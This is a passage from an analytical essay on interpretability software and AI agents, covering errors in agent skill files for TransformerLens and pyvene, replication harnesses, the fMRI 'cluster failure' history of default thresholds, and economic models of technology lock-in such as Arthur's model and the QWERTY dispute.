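Lin expects many people to use interp-engine through AI agents, which are language models that write and run code to complete a task. The announcement suggests adding "use the interp-engine.org library" to a prompt. NDIF's page for nnsight 0.8.4 also has a section on giving agents current documentation.

Agents already do some interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one that designed its own experiments for six circuit tasks from earlier papers and seemed competitive with the human analysts. But such comparisons can overestimate an agent, because the underlying model may have memorised the published explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also notes this problem. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on research with sparse autoencoders.

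An agent often gets its instructions from a skill file, a text document that it loads when a task seems to match the file's description. Orchestra Research publishes skill files for several interpretability libraries. One of them, *transformer-lens-interpretability*, calls TransformerLens the "de facto standard library" and includes code for a patching experiment with a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum.

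| Choice | Orchestra Research's file | TransformerLens' own material |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | `HookedTransformer`, which rewrites the weights | Current README: TransformerBridge, with raw weights |
| Metric | Logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" | No default; loss and logit difference as examples |
| Direction | Clean activations into the corrupted run | The same |
| Patching code | A loop written out by hand | Ready-made helpers |
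| Hooks after a run | Stay active until the user resets them | The library removes them |

The experiment is reasonable, and the logit difference is the metric that Zhang and Nanda recommend. But the file justifies it only with the advice to choose a metric that captures the difference in behaviour. An agent that follows the example will make a defensible choice without being told fully why it is defensible.

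Other parts of the file contain mistakes. The warning about hooks is wrong for the command it describes, but following it only leads to an unnecessary reset, which does no harm. The advice on LayerNorm has a more serious error. Its code reads the learned scale from a model loaded with the default settings, which fold the scale into other weights. This line should therefore fail, and the agent will at least notice.

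The induction-head test is worse, because it runs normally and can give the wrong answer. It uses three tokens, A B A, and scores heads on how much they attend from the second A to B, the token after the first A. B is also the token before the second A, so a head that always attends to the previous token gets a high score too. GPT-2 small has such heads, including some in the IOI circuit. A longer sequence, A B C D A, would distinguish the two kinds of head, because an induction head would attend to B and a previous-token head would attend to D.

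Orchestra Research's *pyvene-interventions* uses a different metric for much the same experiment. Its example of causal tracing, another name for activation patching, uses the probability of the correct token as the score, the measure Zhang and Nanda argue against. The IOI example in the same file uses the logit difference. The file gives no reason for either choice. The tracing example corrupts the prompt by replacing every word after "The" with hash marks, which a comment labels "Noise". The original method instead adds random numbers to the vectors of the important tokens and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

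A user's wording could therefore determine the metric. Both files' descriptions mention activation patching, but only the pyvene description mentions causal tracing. A user who asks for causal tracing may get the pyvene file, with a probability as the metric, while a user who asks for activation patching may get either file. Neither user will know that the agent made a choice unless it explains it.

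Instructions can also become outdated. An older copy of NDIF's guide for agents zeroes a GPT-2 layer with `output[0][:] = 0`, so an agent that runs that line with the current nnsight will make the same silent batch error that human users make.

Different agents can load the same skill file. Nous Research's *Saelens* page offers Orchestra Research's SAELens file as an optional skill for Nous's Hermes agent. If agents from two companies load this file and choose the same settings, their agreement is no more independent than that of two people who followed the same tutorial.

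### A replication harness

Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication is a harness, a set of instructions and code that guides an agent through repeating a published study on other models. Lin and colleagues reprint a prompt for it that instructs an agent to replicate the paper *Geometry of Truth* on a small Qwen model and submit the results to the project. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

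This could greatly reduce the work of testing whether a finding holds beyond the original model. Lin and colleagues also hope the harness will encourage standard tables, validation and outputs, and want to compare its results with replications by people. That comparison is important because the harness keeps part of the procedure fixed while the model changes, so if its definition of success is too lenient, it will be too lenient for all six models. An agent's training data may also include the original paper's findings, which could influence how it interprets an unclear result.

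### How agents choose libraries

Studies of general programming suggest that language models favour well-known libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. The libraries that models recommended only weakly predicted the ones they used in code.

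Those models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, and the prompts asked for an external library. Newer agents often avoid outside tools. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on 2,430 open-ended requests. Custom code was the agent's most common choice overall and appeared in 12 of 20 categories. This count somewhat favours custom code, which can appear in many categories, while each outside tool belongs to only one. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that the later Claude Fable picked outside vendors less than any model before it.

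These results come from ordinary software projects, where a typical request is to add caching. They may not apply to interpretability, but they plausibly could. A PyTorch hook takes only a few lines, so a capable agent might write its own instead of using TransformerLens or nnsight. The agent's usual choices would then replace the libraries' defaults, and they could be just as uniform if most researchers use the same few models.

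Skill files may have the opposite effect. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises research finding that skills mostly give agents a procedure to follow (65.7% of cases) and rarely supply missing knowledge (4.5%). It also cites a study in which skills changed how agents worked but hardly affected how often they passed the tests. However, *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which carefully prepared skills raised task completion by 16.2 percentage points. If skills mainly change procedure, passing tests won't show whether the procedure was good.

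Agents could also weaken lock-in, because they can translate old code into a new library in far less time than a person would need to learn that library. It is unclear whether researchers use them this way. One marketplace lists 668 installs of Orchestra Research's *Transformer Lens Interpretability* skill, but an install doesn't show that an agent loaded the file or that the user would otherwise have chosen another library. To test the effect of skill files directly, researchers could give agents the same interpretability question many times, with and without the files and without naming a library, and record which library, weights and metric the agents use.

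## Brain-imaging software as a comparison

Neuroscientists who use functional MRI (fMRI) adopted a few shared software packages long before interpretability researchers did. They have since tested how much their results depend on these packages, using more data and far more analysts than the circuit studies described so far.

### From scans to a map

An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds. It records them in tens of thousands of voxels, small cubes about 3 millimetres wide. To turn the recordings into a map of active regions, researchers usually take four steps:

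1. Correct for head movement, align each brain to a common template, and blur the images slightly (smoothing).
2. For each person and voxel, estimate how closely the signal follows the timing of the task.
3. Test each voxel across the whole group.
4. Choose a threshold and report the regions that pass it.

The last step is difficult because there are so many tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gives the example of 100,000 voxels tested at a threshold of p < 0.001, where about 100 would pass by chance. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon and found "active" voxels, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. According to *Go Figure* (2025), people often cite the salmon as evidence that fMRI is unreliable, although the study's message was only that researchers should make this correction.

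The most common correction uses clusters. The software keeps the voxels that pass a cluster-defining threshold, such as p = 0.01 or the stricter p = 0.001. It then works out how large a group of neighbouring voxels could arise by chance and reports only larger groups. When there is no real effect, an analysis should report a cluster only 5% of the time. The percentage of such analyses that actually report one is called the familywise error rate.

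Three packages carry out most of this work: SPM from University College London, FSL from Oxford, and AFNI from the US National Institutes of Health. *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results* (Bowring, Maumet and Nichols, 2019) cites an estimate that these packages account for 80% of published results. All three are free and cover every step from the raw scans to the final map, which probably explains much of their success. With them, a psychology lab could run a study without writing its own image-alignment code or working out the statistics of clusters.

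### False positives in resting brains

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested whether the packages kept the error rate at 5%. They analysed scans of healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task, for example in alternating 10-second blocks of task and rest. In one version, they drew 20 people at random, split them into two groups of ten, and compared the groups. No real difference should exist, so any cluster the software found was a false positive. They ran 1,000 such analyses for each combination of settings, and at a 5% error rate about 50 of them should have produced a cluster.

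With a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, up to 600 gave false positives. The stricter threshold of 0.001 lowered the error rate considerably, though it usually stayed above 5%. A popular rule of thumb, a threshold of 0.001 with a minimum size of ten voxels, gave false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses with nearly every tool. The preprint covered about two million analyses. The final paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), covered about three million, and the highest error rate rose to 70%, according to Mehler's *Journal Club on "Cluster Failure"*.

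The packages' formulas assume that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance, following a bell curve, and that images are equally smooth everywhere in the brain. In real scans, distant voxels were more alike than the formulas assume, so large clusters arose by chance more often than predicted. Permutation tests avoid both assumptions by shuffling the group labels thousands of times to see how large chance clusters get. Their false-positive rate stayed close to 5% in comparisons between two groups, but not always in tests of a single group.

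One FSL method, FLAME1, often had an error rate below 5%, even at the looser threshold. The low rate was partly an artefact of the test. FLAME1 estimates how much the effect varies between people, and that estimate can't be negative. In resting data the true variation is zero, so any error makes the estimate too large and the method too conservative. In a later test on real task data, where both groups had the same effect, FLAME1 did no better than FSL's simpler method.

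### Users kept the defaults

SPM's default threshold was 0.001 and FSL's was 0.01, while AFNI had none. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols gives the thresholds that researchers used in papers from 2010 and 2011:

| Cluster-defining threshold | SPM | FSL | AFNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser than 0.01 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 44 | 9 |
| 0.005 | 48 | 1 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 206 | 11 | 13 |
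| Stricter than 0.001 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 298 | 68 | 57 |

About two thirds of SPM and FSL studies used their package's default threshold, even though users could change it by typing a different number. Only 7% of SPM studies used FSL's default, and 16% of FSL studies used SPM's. If researchers had chosen thresholds on statistical grounds alone, the thresholds should be much more similar across the two packages. Some labs may have picked a package because they liked its statistics, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

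FSL's default had some support when researchers first adopted it. According to a mailing-list reply that the York imaging centre YNiC forwarded to its FSL users, a 1999 paper described 0.01 as just strict enough for accurate results. Studies in 2003 and 2010 found that it wasn't and recommended 0.001. This evidence against the looser threshold was available years before *Cluster failure*, but most FSL users in the table had not acted on it.

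### The correction and the replies

*Cluster failure* implied that the problem could affect all 40,000 published fMRI papers. Nichols later regretted this number and made a rough estimate of the real one:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols used the same method to estimate that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which is arguably the bigger problem. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, saying the error was one of interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

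SPM's developers thought the results supported their package. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) wrote that the formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at high thresholds, and that their failure at low ones is "well known". They repeated the two-group test with SPM's usual threshold of 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. They also used voxels close to the scans' original size, whereas Eklund and colleagues had used the default of 2 millimetres. In *Cluster failure*, a commentary on Eklund and colleagues' paper, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results also depend heavily on voxel size. AFNI's developers, in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they focused on the highest error rates.

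Flandin and Friston also objected that every person in an analysis had the same pretended task timing. If everyone's signal drifted in the same way during the scan, a test could detect a real shared pattern. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) therefore gave each person a different random timing in *Cluster failure revisited*, but the error rates did not fall. They did find that the resting data weren't a perfect null case, because in scans from Oulu, Finland, the signal near a large vein often matched the pretended task. After they cleaned the data and used two-sided tests, the permutation method's error rate fell to about 5%, but FSL's standard formula still gave too many false positives on the cleaned data.

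The critics and SPM's developers disagreed about emphasis, but they agreed that 0.01 is too loose for these formulas, and both could explain why. This is full methodological agreement, supported by both a theoretical reason and a test that anyone can repeat with public data.

### Three studies in three packages

Bowring and colleagues asked whether a published finding would hold if the data were analysed in a different package. They reanalysed three studies in AFNI, FSL and SPM, keeping the procedures as similar as they could. The studies used a balloon gambling game, stories about other people's false beliefs, and an eye-movement task with rewards.

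They compared the resulting maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of voxels active in both maps divided by the sum of the two maps' active voxels. If one map has 300 active voxels, the other has 100, and they share 80, the coefficient is 160/400 = 0.4. A value of 1 means the maps are identical.

In an *Erratum*, Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2020) report that five of their 14 analyses from 2019 contained mistakes, such as comparing the brain's responses to the questions about the stories instead of its responses to the stories themselves. After they corrected these, the Dice coefficients between packages ranged from 0 to 0.769, with an average of 0.38 for the gambling study and 0.71 for increases in activity in the false-belief study. The latter average had been 0.51 before the correction, so user error had caused part of the apparent difference between packages.

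The zero overlap in the false-belief study is less alarming than it sounds, because only AFNI found any region where activity fell significantly, so its map had nothing to overlap with. The packages also found most of the main regions from the original papers, and when Bowring and colleagues matched each full map to terms from the research literature, the best match was the same in every package. They conclude that weak effects may not carry over from one package to another.

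Some differences came from choices that few users would notice. In the gambling study, FSL analyzed about 252,000 voxels and SPM about 175,000, because the packages draw the edge of the usable brain image differently. FSL could therefore report activity in places that SPM did not analyze. Switching between the standard formulas and permutation tests within a package usually changed the map less than switching packages did, and most Dice coefficients for these within-package comparisons were above 0.8.

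### Seventy teams

Bowring and colleagues tried to hold the analysis constant, whereas Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) let it vary. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, they gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, teams could start from raw or preprocessed data and had to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task.

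No two teams used the same procedure, and their answers varied considerably, even among teams whose maps were highly correlated before they applied a threshold. Similar maps can lead to different answers when their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, if two teams' strongest test scores in a region are 3.0 and 3.2 and both require 3.1, the first team answers no and the second answers yes. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

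Working researchers made these choices and were willing to submit them, which is an advantage over Mahale's grid of circuits, where a program combined settings mechanically. But the teams changed many things at once, so it is harder to tell which choice caused a disagreement.

### What the field changed

Developers changed the statistics first. They gave AFNI a model in which similarity between voxels falls off more slowly with distance, then added permutation tests, which were already available for SPM and FSL. When Eklund and colleagues tested the new model in 2018 on single groups from Beijing, its error rate was still too high at the strict threshold, as were those of the standard methods in SPM and FSL. They note that a newer AFNI method does better. The reasons for these changes are public and other groups have tested them, so the changes reflect agreement on method. The agreement is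 incomplete, since Flandin and Friston still prefer formulas to permutation for routine use.

Shared formats had a different purpose, which was to make studies comparable. The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) specifies how to name and arrange the files from a scanning study, but two labs can both use it and disagree about every step of the analysis. The Neuroimaging Data Model (NIDM) describes analysed results in a common format, because the three packages "broadly conduct the same analysis" but describe basic concepts differently (Pauli, Bowring and colleagues, 2016, *Exploring fMRI Results Space*). Researchers can also upload complete statistical maps to the website NeuroVault. Nichols had called it shameful that the field spent 25 years publishing only pictures and tables of peaks, to which nobody could apply a different threshold.

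fMRIPrep, a program that standardises preprocessing, does some of both. It takes data in BIDS format and combines tools from several packages, including FSL and AFNI, so its developers have chosen a method for each step. But *Pain-Related Fear*, a study that used it, mentions that it "requires minimal user input", and a researcher can run it without knowing why those tools were chosen. Its wide use is therefore weak evidence that users agree with its methods. It does make them easier to trace, because it writes a description of what it did for researchers to include in their papers. Later choices stay with the user. In *Independent replications reveal anterior and posterior cingulate cortex activation*, for instance, the researchers ran fMRIPrep and then smoothed the data by 6 millimetres themselves. The packages' own defaults had been 4, 5 and 8.

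Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended that researchers analyse the same data in several ways and report all the results. To help researchers study how the choice of analysis affects results, *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides maps from 24 typical procedures applied to data from 1,080 people. Reporting many analyses shows readers how far a result depends on the settings, without requiring anyone to agree on the best ones. Combining the results into one answer requires further assumptions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* assumes that every procedure is correct, but if the procedures share a fault, their average will have it too.

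### How far the comparison holds

The best-supported parallel concerns defaults. Researchers in both fields rely on a few packages with settings that are easy to change, and the table of thresholds shows that most SPM and FSL users kept the default for an important one. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability, but many papers publish their code, so it should be possible to check how many TransformerLens users turned off weight processing before version 3.0.

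fMRI gives a noisy and indirect record of a brain that will never be in quite the same state again. Old data can also be lost. The salmon scans no longer exist, so *Go Figure* used another dead fish. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can read every activation in GPT-2 small exactly, apart from rounding, and repeat an intervention as often as they like on the same weights. They still have to sample prompts, but measurement noise can't explain why two analysts find different circuits. They also have less excuse for reporting only one specification, because running another usually takes some computing time but no new participants.

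Null cases are harder to use in interpretability than in brain imaging. Eklund and colleagues knew that two random groups of resting people shouldn't differ, so they could check the packages' stated error rate of 5% by counting how often the software found a difference. A circuit's faithfulness score has no stated error rate to check. A trained model that completes the indirect object identification (IOI) sentences must also use some mechanism to do so, so finding one is not in itself a false positive, and researchers have to determine which mechanism the model uses.

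*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this makes the field's problems more fundamental than the one the salmon exposed, which a standard correction could fix. It proposes treating interpretability claims as statistical claims about causes. Networks with random weights are the nearest equivalent to the dead salmon, and tests on them have already revealed flaws in some methods, such as the nonlinear maps that found an IOI algorithm in untrained Pythia models. But these tests can't show which of two circuits in a trained model is correct.

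Researchers can instead build cases where they know the answer, such as compiled Tracr models or Chanin's artificial activations with known features. Brain imaging gives a reason for caution. Before 2016, researchers had mostly validated fMRI statistics on simulated data because real scans were expensive, and Eklund and colleagues argue that the noise of a living brain is very hard to simulate. Tests on a large number of real scans made the packages' false assumptions about that noise much clearer. A method that recovers the right circuit in a compiled model could similarly fail in a trained one, where nobody knows the right circuit.

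## Network effects and reasons in choosing a library

Researchers can easily change a setting in an interpretability library, but switching to another library means learning new commands and doing without colleagues' scripts, as it does with fMRI packages. People who use a library report its bugs, answer questions about it and publish code that others can copy, so each new user makes it a little more useful to the next. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It can leave one library with nearly all the new users even if half of them would have preferred another.

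### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of this process in 1989, having set it out earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each user takes the one that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. If *n*(A) people have already adopted A and *n*(B) have adopted B, then

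value of A = *a* + *r* × *n*(A), and value of B = *b* + *r* × *n*(B).

Here *a* and *b* depend on the user's taste, and *r* is the amount each earlier adopter adds. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once A's lead, *n*(A) − *n*(B), is greater than (*b* − *a*)/*r*.

Suppose A and B are two interpretability libraries. Half the users value A at 10 and B at 8, the other half value them the other way round, and each existing user adds 1. The critical lead is then (10 − 8)/1 = 2. One possible sequence of users is:

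| User | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth user would have chosen B if neither A nor B had any users yet, but chooses A. In what Arthur calls lock-in, everyone after that also chooses A, whatever they prefer, and A's lead keeps growing.

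If users who find the two libraries equally good follow their own taste, the lead goes up or down by 1 with equal probability until one library is 3 ahead. When A's lead is *x*, A wins with probability (*x* + 3)/6. That is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 if the first user prefers A, and 5/6 if the second does too. On average, the contest ends after nine users. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation, treats the process as a version of the gambler's ruin problem, but its formula for this evenly balanced case swaps A and B.

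Lock-in is much slower if each adopter adds less. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a version of Arthur's example with the same tastes but with each adopter adding only 0.1. One side then needs a lead of more than 20, which takes 441 users on average. Arthur also points out that both technologies can survive if the benefits level off. If other users could never add more than 1.5 to a library's value, the less-liked library would be worth at most 9.5, and nobody would give up their favourite. Such levelling off seems plausible for software, since the thousandth answered question on a forum probably helps less than the tenth.

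In a second example, all users have the same preferences but still end up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15. B would have been worth 19 with the same number of adoptions, but it is still worth 4 because nobody has adopted it.

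### The QWERTY dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the typewriter keyboard is a real case of this kind. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. By about 1880 the United States had only some 5,000 QWERTY machines, and newer designs without typebars didn't have the problem. The ten letters in one rival keyboard's home row can spell over 70% of English words.

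David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to QWERTY from the beginning. Typists and offices both needed training and machines to match, and joining the pool of QWERTY users became cheaper as it grew. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

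Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak keyboard. David, who considered Dvorak superior, had cited US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on it was recovered within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such large gains was dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert prefers an estimate of about 10%, but agrees that switching would cost more than it was worth.

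Liebowitz and Margolis made a broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. History can determine which of two equally good options wins, which does no harm. It can also leave people with a choice that turns out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They count a case as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. They doubt that such errors last, because anyone who recognises the better option can profit from it. In Arthur's second example, an owner of B could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

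Their view has some experimental support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 article by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for lasting use of an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. Puffert's best counterexample is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimates that replacing the wagons and the equipment built around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the coal industry and the railways.

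The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is weaker for free software, because nobody can subsidise the early users of an open library and charge the later ones. A company or a funder could still pay for a better library because it wants the research, but it would have to notice the problem and care about it.

### What users of a library share

TransformerLens has had advantages similar to QWERTY's. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, one supporter counted over 500 public code repositories that depended on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Callum McDougall wrote there that it had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA", a course that trains people for technical AI safety work. Graduates of a course built on TransformerLens already know how to use it when they join a research group, much as trained typists already knew QWERTY when they started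 a job.

Pretrained artefacts add to these network effects. Many sparse autoencoders in the SAELens catalogue are filed under TransformerLens hook names, and circuit-tracer normally runs on `HookedTransformer`. Nanda's demonstration notebook supplies a working patching experiment that needs only a new prompt. The developers of candle-mi copied the hook names, adapting their software to users' habits as rival typewriter makers had adapted their machines.

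Skills probably transfer better between libraries than between keyboards. Someone who has learned what a hook, a cache and a clean run are in TransformerLens already knows most of what they need for nnsight, while touch typing on QWERTY helps little on Dvorak. Researchers can also use two libraries in one project, whereas users in Arthur's model must choose one technology.

Other libraries did gain users. By the end of April 2025, pyvene had 738 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 81 forks (users' own copies), according to the listing for Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* (2023). Other packages now build on nnsight. One is *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which explains a model's predictions through concepts found in its activations. It uses nnsight to get the activations and takes most of its 15 methods for learning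 concepts from another package. The paper's comparison of existing tools groups TransformerLens, nnsight and nnterp as tools for accessing a model's activations, and lists SAELens under learning features from them. Libraries that do different jobs don't compete in Arthur's sense, since adopting one doesn't displace the other.

Arthur thought that lock-in most often begins with a sensible choice. People adopt a technology, such as the programming language FORTRAN, because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, everything around it depends on it. TransformerLens was a sensible choice at first, because its single rewritten transformer suited researchers who worked on GPT-2 and similar models. The rest of Arthur's account fits it less well, because as the models people wanted to study became larger and more varied, nnsight attracted users and TransformerLens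 replaced its core design.

### Licences, wrappers and cheap rewriting

One reason a library is easier to abandon than a keyboard or a railway wagon is that its licence may let users change it. pyvene's Apache licence and Interpreto's MIT licence let anyone copy, modify and publish the code. If the maintainers choose a bad default, a user can make a version with a better one. But someone then has to maintain that version, and few researchers want to.

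Wrappers such as nnterp make it easier to move between models, and could make it easier to move between libraries if they supported more than one. Compatibility layers help users move from one version of a library to the next, but they also preserve old conventions. TransformerLens 3.0 still accepts the old hook names, so users don't have to rewrite their notebooks or learn the new names. Larson calls this layer "a deliberate choice, not a permanent fixture" and warns that it takes real work to maintain.

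AI agents could matter more than either. Larson was working on a tool in which Claude drafts the code that connects TransformerLens to a new model architecture. An agent can also translate a researcher's old experiments into another library. That removes the effort of switching, which is only one of David's conditions for lock-in. The benefit of using what everyone else uses would remain, unless the agent could also translate other people's notebooks and saved features whenever the researcher wanted them. If it could, each existing user in the model would add much less to a library's appeal, so a library would need a far larger lead before lock-in occurred.

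None of this makes users think harder about their settings. A faithful translation of code into a new library keeps the old metric and ablation, as it should, so an unexamined choice can survive the change. David mentions an Apple computer with a switch that instantly turned its QWERTY keyboard into a Dvorak one, and doubts that many people would use it. Flipping the switch was easy, but typists still had to learn the Dvorak layout. Turning off weight processing in TransformerLens took no new skill, so lock-in may help explain why researchers stayed with the library but not why they kept that default.

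### One maintainer at a time

A standard can depend on very few people, as the funding appeal on Manifund shows. Bryce Meyer, then the lead developer of TransformerLens, asked for $10,000 to spend two months on the new way of loading models, plus $3,000 for a less experienced contributor. With $30,000 in total, Meyer could have managed the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for two months of the work and disclosed a conflict of interest because several of Nanda's projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

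Meyer then had to step back, and Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 about ten weeks later. Larson is a software engineer with ten years' experience, mainly in business software, who had worked with Meyer on other projects, heard about interpretability from him, and started contributing only the previous autumn. Having an engineer take over may have been good for the library, since its worst problems were engineering problems. But hundreds of projects depended on the library, and it found its new maintainer through a personal connection. Without that connection, the release might have come much later or looked different. Arthur calls such events "historical small events".

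No single person imposed the new default. Meyer had done much of the design, many others contributed code, and the work was visible on a public development branch for months, so users who cared about weight processing had a chance to object. Those who didn't object may have agreed, trusted the maintainers, or never looked at the branch.

### Packages of theory and technique

In the model so far, people choose a library because it is useful. Some sociologists of science would object that a tool can have a theory built into it, so that people who adopt the tool come to share the theory too.

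In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Fujimura describes such a case from the 1970s and 1980s. Molecular biologists offered other cancer researchers a "package" that combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes (oncogenes) with techniques for cutting, copying and recombining DNA. At first only specialists could use the techniques. Once they were standardised, an ordinary laboratory could buy the materials, follow the procedures and produce results quickly enough to satisfy its funders. US National Institutes of Health funding for work on genetic manipulation in cancer research rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. As well as sharing tools, many researchers came to define cancer as a disease of DNA.

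Fujimura's account also supports the opposite conclusion. By 1984, she writes, researchers joined "primarily because it was a bandwagon". The package made problems "doable", meaning scientists could expect to finish them with the money, skills and time available. That is a good reason to choose a project, but it isn't evidence for the oncogene theory. The funding figures would look the same whether biologists joined for the theory, for the techniques, or because everyone else was joining.

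Interpretability libraries differ in how much theory their users have to accept. Someone who uses TransformerLens to save activations commits to almost none. pyvene's developers have a theory, but users can set neurons to zero without relying on it. circuit-tracer is closer to Fujimura's package, because a user can't make an attribution graph without first replacing the model's MLPs with sparse features, which means treating those features as the units worth tracing. A student who learns interpretability by making such graphs may come to think of models this way before reading any argument for it. This could lead to real agreement on method if the student later learned the arguments and found them convincing.

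In their study of the Berkeley zoology museum, Star and Griesemer give a different explanation of how shared tools work. They write that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation" in science or in any other kind of work. They credit the museum's success to standard methods and to what they call boundary objects, such as a collection of specimens or a standard form. Different groups can use these objects for their own purposes, but the objects stay recognisable to all of them.

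Neuronpedia's graph files fit this description well. Hanna and colleagues treated a graph as a hypothesis to test, while Kenney treated graphs as networks in which to count patterns, and neither had to accept the other's view of what a graph means. In a later paper, *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star complained that people who borrowed the concept paid too much attention to this flexibility. They neglected the practical needs that shape the object, and the way people move between a loose shared version and a more exact one for their own work. Here the file format is the loose version, and each researcher makes a more exact one by choosing which nodes to group and what to change.

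The museum also shows that a method can long outlast enthusiasm for it. When Star and Griesemer wrote in 1989, staff found Grinnell's rules for recording specimens quaint and overly fastidious, but the museum still taught and followed them, and its field manuals resembled his course handouts from 1913. The rules may have survived partly from habit, and partly because they kept new records comparable with those from 1913, a benefit that grows with each year of consistent records. A laboratory that has always measured the effects of patching by logit difference has a similar reason to continue, even if another metric would be slightly better for a new experiment.

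### Which ideas the software favours

Arthur's model concerns which tool wins, but a shared tool can also affect which research ideas win. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe an idea succeeding because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker gives programming languages as one example. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which handled logical rules well, and most AI research was about systems built from such rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so researchers working on them mostly used lower-level languages such as C++. Convenient software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s. Hooker thinks the long popularity of rule-based AI can't easily be separated from how well it suited the tools, but admits that nobody can rerun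 history with different tools.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language technology, adds that ideas also shape tools, since researchers build tools for the ideas they already favour. TransformerLens, for example, has hook points for individual attention heads because Nanda and others already thought that heads were worth studying. If many papers then report findings about heads, both the papers and the hook points may come from the same belief. A lottery can also have benefits. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that concentrating on approaches that suit existing hardware can speed up progress but delay ideas that don't fit.

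Making code easier to rewrite should help neglected ideas more than neglected libraries. A researcher can study a quantity that has no hook point with one working piece of code, even if nobody else adopts it, and an agent may be able to write that code in an afternoon.

### Reading adoption counts

Stars, forks, downloads, citations and dependent repositories measure different things. A star can mean that someone meant to look at a library later. Downloads can far exceed the number of people who chose a library, because installing one package also downloads every package it requires, and automated tests may install the same package many times a day. A citation shows that a researcher mentioned the library's paper, which may describe an old version. A dependent repository is better evidence, because its code needs the library, but it may be an abandoned student project.

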